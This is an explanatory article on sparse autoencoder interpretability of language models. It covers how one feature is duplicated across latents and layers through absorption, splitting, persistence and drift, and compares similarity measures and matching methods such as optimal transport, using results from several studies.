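# Duplicated features across layers and latents in sparse dictionary explanations

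## What does it mean to explain a model by naming a sparse latent?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network. One of its main methods breaks the network's internal activity into a few entries from a large learned dictionary and describes each entry in plain language, such as "responds to coffee" or "responds to words beginning with S". Researchers then explain a behaviour by listing the active entries or diagramming how they affect one another. The method assumes that properties of the model and dictionary entries match one to one. But the same property often appears in several entries, within one layer and across many, so an explanation that names a single entry leaves out the rest.

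The omission matters most for the uses that first drew safety researchers to the method. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023), an early application to language models, described an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it will not deceive or do other dangerous things. Such a guarantee would require each listed feature to cover every case that fits its description.

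### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention block moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

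Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs so far. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The picture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who pointed out two consequences. Information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer actively removes it, so whatever layer 3 contributes is normally still there at layers 4 and 5. And the stream is crowded. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so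 by the middle of a 50-layer model the earlier layers hold about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results.

### Directions and superposition

Most work in the area assumes that the model represents a property as a direction in this space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + …,

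in which each φ is the direction of one feature and each α measures how strongly that feature is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. Its vector should contain separate terms for tennis, for each player, for a championship match and for an event in England. The best-known evidence is older and comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues also collect counterexamples, among them features that need several dimensions at once, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

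A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks exploit this. In one experiment, a network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, and this is tolerable only if few features are active together.

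It is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Either way, single neurons are poor units of explanation, and researchers need another way to find the directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

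The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a model they leave unchanged. It takes an activation vector a, usually the residual stream at one layer, and computes

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder. It produces a list f of activations, one number for each latent, and σ is a function such as ReLU that turns negative values into zero. A latent fires when its activation is above zero. The second line, the decoder, builds an approximation â of the original vector. For each latent that fires, it takes one column of W_dec, called the latent's decoder direction, scales it by the activation, and adds up the results. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the activation as how much a latent contributes and the decoder direction as what it contributes. There are many more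 latents than dimensions in the vector. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, includes dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for each of the 32 layers, eight times the width of the stream.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a large body of text:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (|f_1| + |f_2| + …).

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises activation, and the constant λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of latents on every token, too many for anyone to interpret. Researchers care about L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but gradient-based training can't minimise a count directly because small changes in f almost never alter it. The loss therefore uses the sum of activation magnitudes instead. The SAE could lower this sum without becoming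 sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so trainers usually fix each column's length at one. Recent work such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same equations and two-part loss. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent.

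Neither term of the loss rewards a latent for covering every case of a property. When one active latent can represent the same information as two, the sparsity term favours using one, which causes a failure called absorption. The loss also doesn't connect the dictionary at one layer with that at the next, because each SAE is trained separately.

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a property that the model represents and for a unit that the SAE has learned. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reserve "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the property, which a latent may or may not capture. Asking how many latents a feature has requires this distinction.

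### From latent to explanation

A newly trained latent is identified only by its index. To find out what it represents, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the latent activates most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Because each layer has tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually have another language model read the passages. This model, the explainer, writes a label from the top examples, and a second model, the judge, uses the label to predict the latent's activation on new passages. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

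In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) followed the procedure with the public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Latent 9463 at layer 18 is automatically labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and fires on "coffee" and "espresso" in English, German and Japanese text. A latent at layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The explainer was evidently given many examples about coffee and few about coffins.

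A label of this kind summarises inputs, so researchers intervene on the latent to test whether it affects what the model does. They can ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero and measuring what changes, or steer it by amplifying or reversing the activation. When Ronge and colleagues gave the model the opening "My favorite drink is", it continued with a margarita, but with the layer-18 coffee latent turned up, it continued with coffee. With the latent turned down, the model no longer named coffee as the Brazilian-grown part of a Swedish breakfast and wrote "100% natural" instead. Steering also showed that the label at layer 29 was bad, because suppressing that latent made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

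Latents that pass such tests can become nodes in a circuit, a diagram in which arrows show how active components influence one another and the output. A missed copy misleads readers, who take the diagram as an account of the computation. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a latent removes the behaviour (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether its effects are limited to the concept it is supposed to represent (specificity). If removing the latent doesn't remove the behaviour, the model may not use the feature for this task, or a second latent may carry the same feature and sustain the behaviour.

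### Linear probes, precision and recall

Settling such cases requires independent evidence of where the feature is present. Researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, where the correct answer is always clear. They gave the model lines of the form "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained probes to recognise the first letter from the residual stream at the word, holding out a fifth of the words for testing. A probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations, and the model may not use it.

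Precision and recall measure how well a latent's firing matches a property. Precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that have the property, and recall is the share of the tokens with the property that it fires on. If a test contains 100 tokens that start with S, and a latent fires on 50 tokens, 45 of which start with S, its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.45. The F1 score combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high.

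Reading a latent's top-activating examples tests its precision but is almost useless for testing recall, because the reader never sees the passages where the latent failed to fire. Chanin and colleagues found that recall is a weak point. They tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 2B model, and picked the latent in each dictionary closest to the probe for each letter. None of the dictionaries matched the probes' performance. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse, so training for more or less sparsity trades one kind of error for the other.

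### One feature, several latents: "starts with S"

At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most such words, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". The probe classifies "short" as an S-word and the model can spell it, so the information is present. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, and anyone reading its top examples would think it was about that one word. Chanin and colleagues ablated the active latents one at a time and measured the model's preference for the correct first letter over the other 25. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. An explanation of the model's spelling that named only latent 6510 would therefore be wrong about "short", and a reader couldn't tell this from the latent's label.

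In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent supplies the general latent's direction in those cases. In feature splitting, several latents divide a feature more cleanly, into parts that a reader can recognise. For example, one layer-0 latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". In cross-layer repetition, the dictionaries of different layers contain separate latents for the same feature, so "starts with S" can have one main latent at layer 3 and another at layer 4, each with its own set of exceptions.

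Splitting does the least harm, provided the researcher finds all the parts, and it may not be permanent. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. About 70% of the features recovered by dictionaries of around 4,000 latents had a match at every larger size tested. In some hierarchies, the general feature faded as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. But embedding models are a different setting from the residual stream of a text generator, and the dictionaries researchers use to study circuits do contain split features.

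*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) directly checks whether features repeat across layers. It pairs latents at layers 5 and 6 by similarity, then scores how close their automatic labels are in meaning, with higher scores meaning closer. The most similar pairs averaged 0.682 and the least similar 0.157. Most of the close pairs were latents for a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Scott", which is an especially easy case.

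Ronge and colleagues found five latents with coffee labels at layer 18 and more than 150 across the model's 32 layers. They chose ten test phrases to suit each of the five labels but could not tell the latents apart by which phrases activated them. Yet one of the five responds mainly to whatever follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Three latents, at layers 6, 19 and 29, share the exact label "references to coffee", but they fire on different parts of the same text and steer the model differently. The one at layer 29 is the coffin latent. Some of the 150 are surely copies, and others only have similar labels. Telling which are which requires comparing the latents themselves, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do it: by decoder direction, by the inputs on which they fire, and by their effect on the model's output.

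## When do two latents count as the same feature?

Take two latents, j and k, from dictionaries for the same layer. Write f_j(x) for the activation of latent j on an input x, and d_j for its decoder direction, scaled to length one. E stands for the average over inputs, and G for the rest of the model, which turns the layer's activation vector a into an output such as the scores for the next token. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines three similarities:

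decoder similarity = d_j · d_k

co-activation = E[f_j f_k] / √(E[f_j²] E[f_k²])

causal similarity = E[e_j · e_k] / √(E[‖e_j‖²] E[‖e_k‖²]), with e_j = G(a − f_j d_j) − G(a).

Here e_j is the change in the output when a researcher ablates latent j on one input. All three formulas are cosines. Decoder similarity compares the two latents' directions, co-activation compares their activations across inputs, and causal similarity compares the output changes from ablating each one across inputs. Co-activation lies between 0 and 1 because activations can't be negative, while the other two can go down to −1. Decoder similarity takes the least compute, since it needs only the trained weights. Co-activation requires running the model on text, and causal similarity requires rerunning the later layers for every ablation.

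Researchers also compare latents by their written labels, but this is a looser test, because matching labels show little more than that the latents' top examples look alike. As with the coffee latents, one label can cover latents that behave differently. Labels can also look convincing when the model has learned nothing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and the automatic labels could still get high scores.

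### How the tests come apart

Decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. Suppose the activation vector is always z times a fixed direction g. One latent could fire when z is at most 2 and another when z is above 2, both with decoder g, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0. Real dictionaries contain pairs much like this, a pattern called feature sharding. The opposite happens when the vector is always z times the sum of two perpendicular directions and each direction has its own latent. The two latents always fire together at equal strength, so their co-activation is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

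Causal similarity depends on both of the other quantities, and the relation is exact in a simplified setting. If an ablation is a small change, then e_j ≈ −f_j J d_j, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each coordinate of a. Assume also that J is the same for every input. It then comes out of the averages:

E[e_j · e_k] = E[f_j f_k] (J d_j · J d_k), and E[‖e_j‖²] = E[f_j²] ‖J d_j‖².

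Dividing gives

linearised causal similarity = co-activation × cos(J d_j, J d_k).

The second factor is the cosine between the two decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them.

Causal similarity can't exceed co-activation in size, because a cosine is at most 1. Two latents that never fire together therefore score zero, whatever they write. For example, if one latent carries "starts with S" in lowercase words and another carries it in capitalised words, both may push the model towards the same answer, but the formula gives zero because it compares effects on the same input. A search for copies based on causal similarity alone would miss this pair, though decoder similarity would find it.

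The transformed cosine causes errors in the other direction. Two latents with perpendicular decoders have identical effects per unit of activation if the later layers respond only to the sum of the two decoder directions. Nearly parallel decoders can also have opposite effects. Suppose two decoders share a large component that the later layers ignore, but differ in the sign of a component one tenth as large that the later layers use. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but their linearised effects point in opposite directions whenever both latents fire.

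In a language model, J varies with the input, so the bound holds for a version of co-activation that gives more weight to inputs where the latents have larger effects. The linear formula can also be inaccurate when an ablation is large. For a model with the single output z + Kz³, the slope at z = 0 is 1 for every K, but removing a contribution of size 1 at that point changes the output by 1 + K. The formula explains why the tests differ, but it can't replace running the ablations.

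### One latent against several

All three similarities compare latents in pairs, which causes trouble when one latent in dictionary A corresponds to two in dictionary B. Define a latent's energy as E[f²], its average squared activation. Suppose that latent j in A has activation z, and that B divides its inputs between latents k₁ and k₂. Each has the same decoder direction as j, and each fires at strength z on its own share of the inputs and nowhere else. If k₁ has 90% of the energy and k₂ has 10%, the co-activations are

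ρ(j, k₁) = 0.9 / √(1 × 0.9) = √0.9 ≈ 0.95

ρ(j, k₂) = 0.1 / √(1 × 0.1) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32.

With a cut-off of 0.7, a common choice for cosines in this literature, a researcher finds k₁ and misses k₂, because a part passes only if it holds at least 49% of the energy. If the feature splits evenly into three, each co-activation is only 0.58, and the researcher would conclude that B lacks the feature. Decoder similarity is 1 for every part, so a researcher using it would find them all, unless the matching procedure allows each latent only one partner, as many do.

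*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* handles such cases with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of piles to another at the lowest total cost. Each latent is a pile whose mass is its share of its dictionary's total energy. Call the shares a_j in dictionary A and b_k in B. A transport plan is a table P of non-negative numbers in which P_jk is the mass that goes from j to k, each row adds up to a_j, and each column adds up to b_k. The chosen plan minimises

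Σ c_jk P_jk + ε KL(P ‖ a ⊗ b), with c_jk = 2(1 − ρ_jk).

The first term penalises moving mass between latents that rarely fire together. The second mildly favours spreading the mass out, and makes the solution unique and quick to compute.

The useful quantity is P_jk / a_j, the fraction of latent j's mass that goes to k. In the split example, it is 0.9 for k₁ and 0.1 for k₂, so the smaller part is still recorded. These figures are exact only when the three latents are considered alone, because in a full dictionary thousands of other latents also affect how the mass is divided.

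Absorption leaves a different pattern. Suppose that in dictionary A a general "starts with S" latent fires on every S-word and a specific latent also fires on "short". In dictionary B the general latent is silent on "short", and a single merged latent carries both contributions there. Let "short" account for 20% of the general latent's energy in A. The two general latents then have a co-activation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and the specific latent has a co-activation of 1 with the merged one. A cut-off of 0.7 produces two tidy pairs and no sign of absorption, because A's general latent and B's merged latent reach only √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The transport plan shows it:

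| Latent in A | Share going to B's general latent | Share going to B's merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | 80% | 20% |
| "short" | 0% | 100% |

The derivation assumes that only these four latents are involved, that the two activations in A stay proportional on "short", that ε is close to zero, and that the cost is based on co-activation. If the general and specific directions push the output in opposite ways, a plan based on causal similarity can send the mass of "short" to B's general latent, even though the two never fire together.

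An experiment with real SAEs shows why fractions are more informative than a yes-or-no answer. It used five SAEs of 64 latents each, trained from different random seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. Latent 21 in one SAE and latent 13 in another both respond mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan assigned 98.75% of latent 21's mass to latent 13, but that mass made up only 54.76% of latent 13's total. Latent 13 therefore covers nearly everything that latent 21 does, while almost half of latent 13's activity corresponds to other latents.

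The answer also varies with the text. The average transport cost between the same five SAEs was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families, mostly because the latents' shares of energy changed. In larger models, the weakly active latents that held the bottom 10% of energy accounted for 28–40% of the cost, while those that held the top 50% accounted for only 16–29%. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) applies transport to one pair of latents at a time. It compares the activation vectors on which each latent fires most strongly and uses the resulting distances to match latents between layers.

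### Does a matching direction mean a matching function?

Most studies that match latents compare decoder directions, usually between two SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. If SAEs found a model's features reliably, the two dictionaries should contain the same latents in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with SAEs of about 32,000 latents. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Many of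 the latents without a counterpart had high-scoring labels, so a researcher with only one of the dictionaries would have missed interpretable latents.

A looser criterion gives a higher figure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted latents from different runs as matching if their decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

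Unmatched latents aren't necessarily noise, though, because the other dictionary can hold the same content in a different combination of latents. The unstable latents of one run span much the same subspace as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, in which 80 features had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because each SAE learned its own set of directions within the plane.

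High cosine similarities can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed. Dictionaries that start with identical directions may stay partly similar through training, so some of the match between them could come from their shared initialization. Cosines also need a baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares matches against random dictionaries and reports that, with limited computing power, reconstruction can look finished while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random level.

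*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports the most extreme gap between direction and function. It compares separately trained copies of a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets, and nine training runs of Pythia-70m, each model with its own SAE. At the later positions in the small model, at least 98% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.5. In the middle layers of Pythia-70m, at least 99% did, with an average best cosine of 0.91–0.93. But when McCann applied one model's SAE to another's activations, the encoder did not work on them, and the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average vector. This happened at every internal position in the small model and from layer 2 onwards in Pythia-70m.

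A single rotation of the activation space, fitted on one batch of text, fixed most of this. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, rose to 0.85–0.99 in Pythia-70m. The firing patterns recovered less well, with the average correlation between a latent's activations on the two models rising from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer.

The high decoder cosines are hard to reconcile with McCann's conclusion that the models differ by an essentially random rotation. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 directions should have a cosine below 0.2. If the SAEs had started from the same random directions and their decoders had moved little in training, the cosines would be high whatever the models had learned. The paper doesn't establish whether this happened. Either way, an SAE failed completely on the other model despite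 a match rate of 98%.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested function directly. It ablated a latent and, separately, its match in an SAE trained from another seed, then compared the changes in the model's output. The models were the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the results may not carry over to language models. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two output changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the original latent. Each setting had 2,560 pairs, matched by decoder direction.

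| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, so the matching finds something real. In these three settings, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above 0.7 failed. Splitting explains few of the failures. When Li replaced each match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE, the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the half-size dictionary.

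A simple formula accounts for most of the results. If c is the decoder similarity, ρ the co-activation and r the ratio of the two latents' overall activation strengths, the relative squared difference between what they add at their own layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

With equal strengths and both similarities at 0.9, this is 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25. With both at 0.7, it is 1.02, slightly worse than ablating nothing, which gives 1. Two latents can therefore pass the customary cut-off on both direction and firing and still be useless as substitutes for each other.

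Li used the formula to predict which pairs would pass. It was wrong on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. At layer 6, the formula added about 0.01 seconds per pair, while measuring the output added just over a second. One wrong prediction persisted on new images. The two latents agreed well at their own layer, with a difference of 0.178, but the later layers amplified the difference to 0.451 at the output.

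## Why does the same feature appear at many layers?

Dictionaries for different layers describe different stages of the residual stream, yet many of them can contain a latent for the same feature. The cause of this repetition affects which latents a circuit diagram can leave out. If the model computes "starts with S" at layer 3 and only keeps it afterwards, the latents at layers 4 to 12 are repeats and can be omitted. But if layers 4 and 5 each contribute to the feature, omitting their latents removes part of the computation from the diagram.

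### Four causes

The simplest cause is that a feature persists in the stream after a layer writes it. Suppose the MLP at layer 3 adds the vector z·d to the stream, where d is the direction for "starts with S" and z measures how strongly the feature is present. Unless some layer cancels it, z·d is still there at layer 6. The SAE at layer 6 has to rebuild the whole stream vector, including what earlier layers added. A dedicated latent can rebuild z·d with a single activation, so the SAE learns its own latent for the feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, point out that circuits built from such dictionaries contain many arrows that only connect a feature to itself one layer later.

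A later layer can also amplify the feature. If the MLP at layer 4 reads z·d and adds 0.5z·d, the stream holds 1.5z·d from then on, with the direction unchanged. Amplification may be useful because stream vectors grow longer with depth, so a contribution of fixed size makes up a shrinking share of them. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed this growth in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*.

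In cross-layer superposition, several layers build the feature together. Adjacent layers add to the same residual stream, so they act almost like two halves of one wider layer, except that the later layer can also read the earlier one's output. If the model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can spread a single step over two layers. Layer 3 might then supply half of the "starts with S" vector and layer 4 the other half, both computed from the same spelling information. The SAE at layer 3 learns a latent for the partial feature, and the SAE at layer 4 learns one for the complete feature. *fmxcoders* (2026) lists both persistence and joint building by parallel MLPs among the ways features come to span layers.

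A feature's direction drifts across layers when an MLP reads the feature along one direction and writes it along another. Lindsey and colleagues trained one dictionary on both the residual stream before an MLP and the MLP's output. Some latents had substantial decoder weight in both places, but each latent's two decoder directions were only weakly aligned on average, with wide variation. They suggest that MLPs relay many features without nonlinear changes "but along a different axis", which would also explain the drift in their crosscoders' decoder directions.

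Small changes in a feature's direction add up across layers. Suppose layer 4 adds a vector perpendicular to z·d and equally long. The feature's new direction then has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with its layer-3 direction. If layer 5 adds another vector of that length, perpendicular to both, the cosine between the layer-4 and layer-5 directions is 0.82, but the cosine between the layer-3 and layer-5 directions is only 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore match layer 3 with layer 4 and layer 4 with layer 5, but not layer 3 with layer 5, even though all three latents fire on the same words and the original z·d is still in the residual stream.

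### An experiment that separates the causes

Lindsey and colleagues saw many features form gradually across layers. They noted that this could reflect cross-layer superposition, but could also happen if one layer produces a feature and the next amplifies it. They thought circuit analysis would be needed to tell which. The natural test is to ablate the feature from the residual stream just before layer ℓ + 1 and see what that layer still adds.

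| Cause | What layer ℓ + 1 normally adds | What it adds after the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | nothing | nothing |
| Amplification | more of the same direction | nothing |
| Cross-layer superposition | another part of the feature | the same part as before |
| Drift | a vector along a new direction | nothing |

Amplification and drift differ only in the direction of the added vector. However, direction alone doesn't prove drift, because layers that build a feature together can add vectors in different directions. The same feature can also appear at many layers for several reasons at once.

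The ablation also has to remove the whole feature. If a second latent in the same dictionary carries part of it, layer ℓ + 1 can still amplify that part, and the amplification will look as if the layers built the feature jointly. Copies within a layer therefore make it harder to explain copies between layers. Most published work measures similarity instead, or runs only parts of this experiment.

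### How many latents have a match at the next layer?

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and compared the activations of every latent with those of every latent one layer later, about six billion pairs. They counted a latent as passed through if its activations had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a latent at the next layer. More than half of the latents at each layer had no such match, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

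Other latents formed long chains. One chain for "panic" has six latents, running from layer 0 to layer 5, and each correlates at 0.96 or more with the next. Their automatic labels vary from "instances of the word 'panic'" to a sense of urgency or crisis, so a search by label could easily have missed some of them.

The 50–80% turnover probably overstates how much the model changes. Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs for the same layer leave many latents unmatched, and some features merge or split between layers rather than vanish. For example, two layer-1 latents for words about current states nearly always fire together with a single layer-2 latent for "currently". A layer-2 latent for "evidence" covers courtrooms, economics and science, while a related layer-4 latent covers only courtrooms. Neither case produces a correlation near 0.95.

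Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the vanished features were still in the stream but missing from the next dictionary. They looked for the old decoder directions in the part of the stream that the next SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. But a feature that had drifted would no longer lie along its old direction, so they could not have found it this way.

Counts based on decoder directions are very different. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* used the same public GPT-2 dictionaries and required only a decoder cosine above 0.3 for a match. By that standard, 86.8% of latents at layer 0 had no counterpart at layer 1, but only 16.0% of latents at layer 1 had none at layer 2. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and below 5% at later transitions. The high mismatch between layers 0 and 1 makes sense because the earliest layer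 mostly represents the current token, and attention then adds context.

Latents for single words stay most similar across this break. Their similarity to their match at layer 1 was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random vectors, compared with 4.0 for latents that respond to many different tokens. For GPT-2's layers 5 and 6, the label score was 0.682 for pairs whose similarity was more than 50 standard deviations above random, and 0.157 for pairs less than 5 above. In Gemma 2 2B, the two scores were closer, at 0.61 and 0.32.

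Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents by their weights, without running the model on any text. Their method gives every latent at one layer exactly one partner at the next and picks the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the weights. They applied it to the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, in which a latent fires only when its input exceeds a learned threshold θ. These thresholds rise with depth as the stream vectors get longer, which the decoder directions, all of length one, don't reflect. The method therefore folds the threshold into the weights before comparing them:

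w_enc → w_enc / θ, b_enc → b_enc / θ, w_dec → θ w_dec, θ → 1.

Folding divides each activation by θ and multiplies its decoder column by θ, so the SAE's output stays the same. This improved the matches between latents. A language model then judged whether the labels of paired latents meant the same thing. Almost no pairs had labels with the same meaning before layer 10, but the number rose from there.

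The paper's main explanation is uneven sparsity. The dictionaries at layers 0 to 5 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68, and a pairing works badly if one dictionary uses twice as many latents per token as its neighbour. Choosing dictionaries with more even L0 values helped the paired latents predict the next layer's stream. But L0 stays between 68 and 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, and the judge still found almost no shared meanings there. Early latents may be harder to label, as Balagansky and colleagues also suggest.

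The result is hard to reconcile with the direction-based count, in which nearly every latent past the first few layers of Gemma 2 2B has a counterpart. But a cosine of 0.3 is a weak requirement, and one-to-one pairing is rigid. It can't match a split feature to two partners, and it assigns a partner even to a latent that has no counterpart. The reported percentage of features that repeat at the next layer therefore depends as much on the matching rule as on the model.

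### How long does a copy last?

Balagansky and colleagues followed matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 through all the later layers. The similarity of the labels declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers. They also tried skipping a layer by encoding the stream at layer t, assigning each activation to the matched latent at layer t + 1, and decoding from there. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. That isn't strong evidence for the matches, however, because past the early layers the skip only did about as well as reusing layer t's own reconstruction. The stream changes little in one layer, so almost any sensible estimate of the next layer's stream works.

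Lawson and colleagues avoided the matching step by training a single SAE on the stream vectors from every layer, with each layer's vector as a separate example. In Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, most latents fired at only one layer on a single prompt, but the layer differed from prompt to prompt, so over ten million tokens the same latents were active at many layers. If persistence alone explained the duplication, a latent would instead switch on at the layer where its feature appears and stay on.

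To measure this, they treated a latent's activation as a distribution over layer numbers and took its variance, which is zero if the latent fires at only one layer. Across all tokens, the average variance for a latent was 54–88% of the variance for all latents pooled. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1–10% of its variance across tokens.

Even a ratio this small is consistent with latents persisting across several layers. In a 24-layer model, activity spread evenly over all layers has a variance of (24² − 1)/12 ≈ 48. If a latent's variance across tokens is 80% of that, or about 38, and it fires equally strongly at five consecutive layers on each token, its variance on a single token is (5² − 1)/12 = 2, which is 5% of 38. The ratio is therefore as consistent with Balagansky and colleagues' five layers as with one. The plots for single prompts are better evidence that most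 latents fire at just one layer.

One explanation is that a feature's direction drifts across layers, so a latent with a fixed direction stops activating for it. Another is that the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each vector, so a feature can stay in the residual stream at constant strength and still be left out when others grow stronger.

Lawson and colleagues tested whether a change of coordinates at each layer could account for the pattern. They applied a tuned lens to the residual stream. This is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that other researchers had trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. They expected latents to stay active across more layers. Latents did so modestly on single prompts, but the figure of 54–88% across tokens fell to 37–41%. This doesn't rule out a better map, because one trained to predict output tokens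 may be the wrong one for aligning features.

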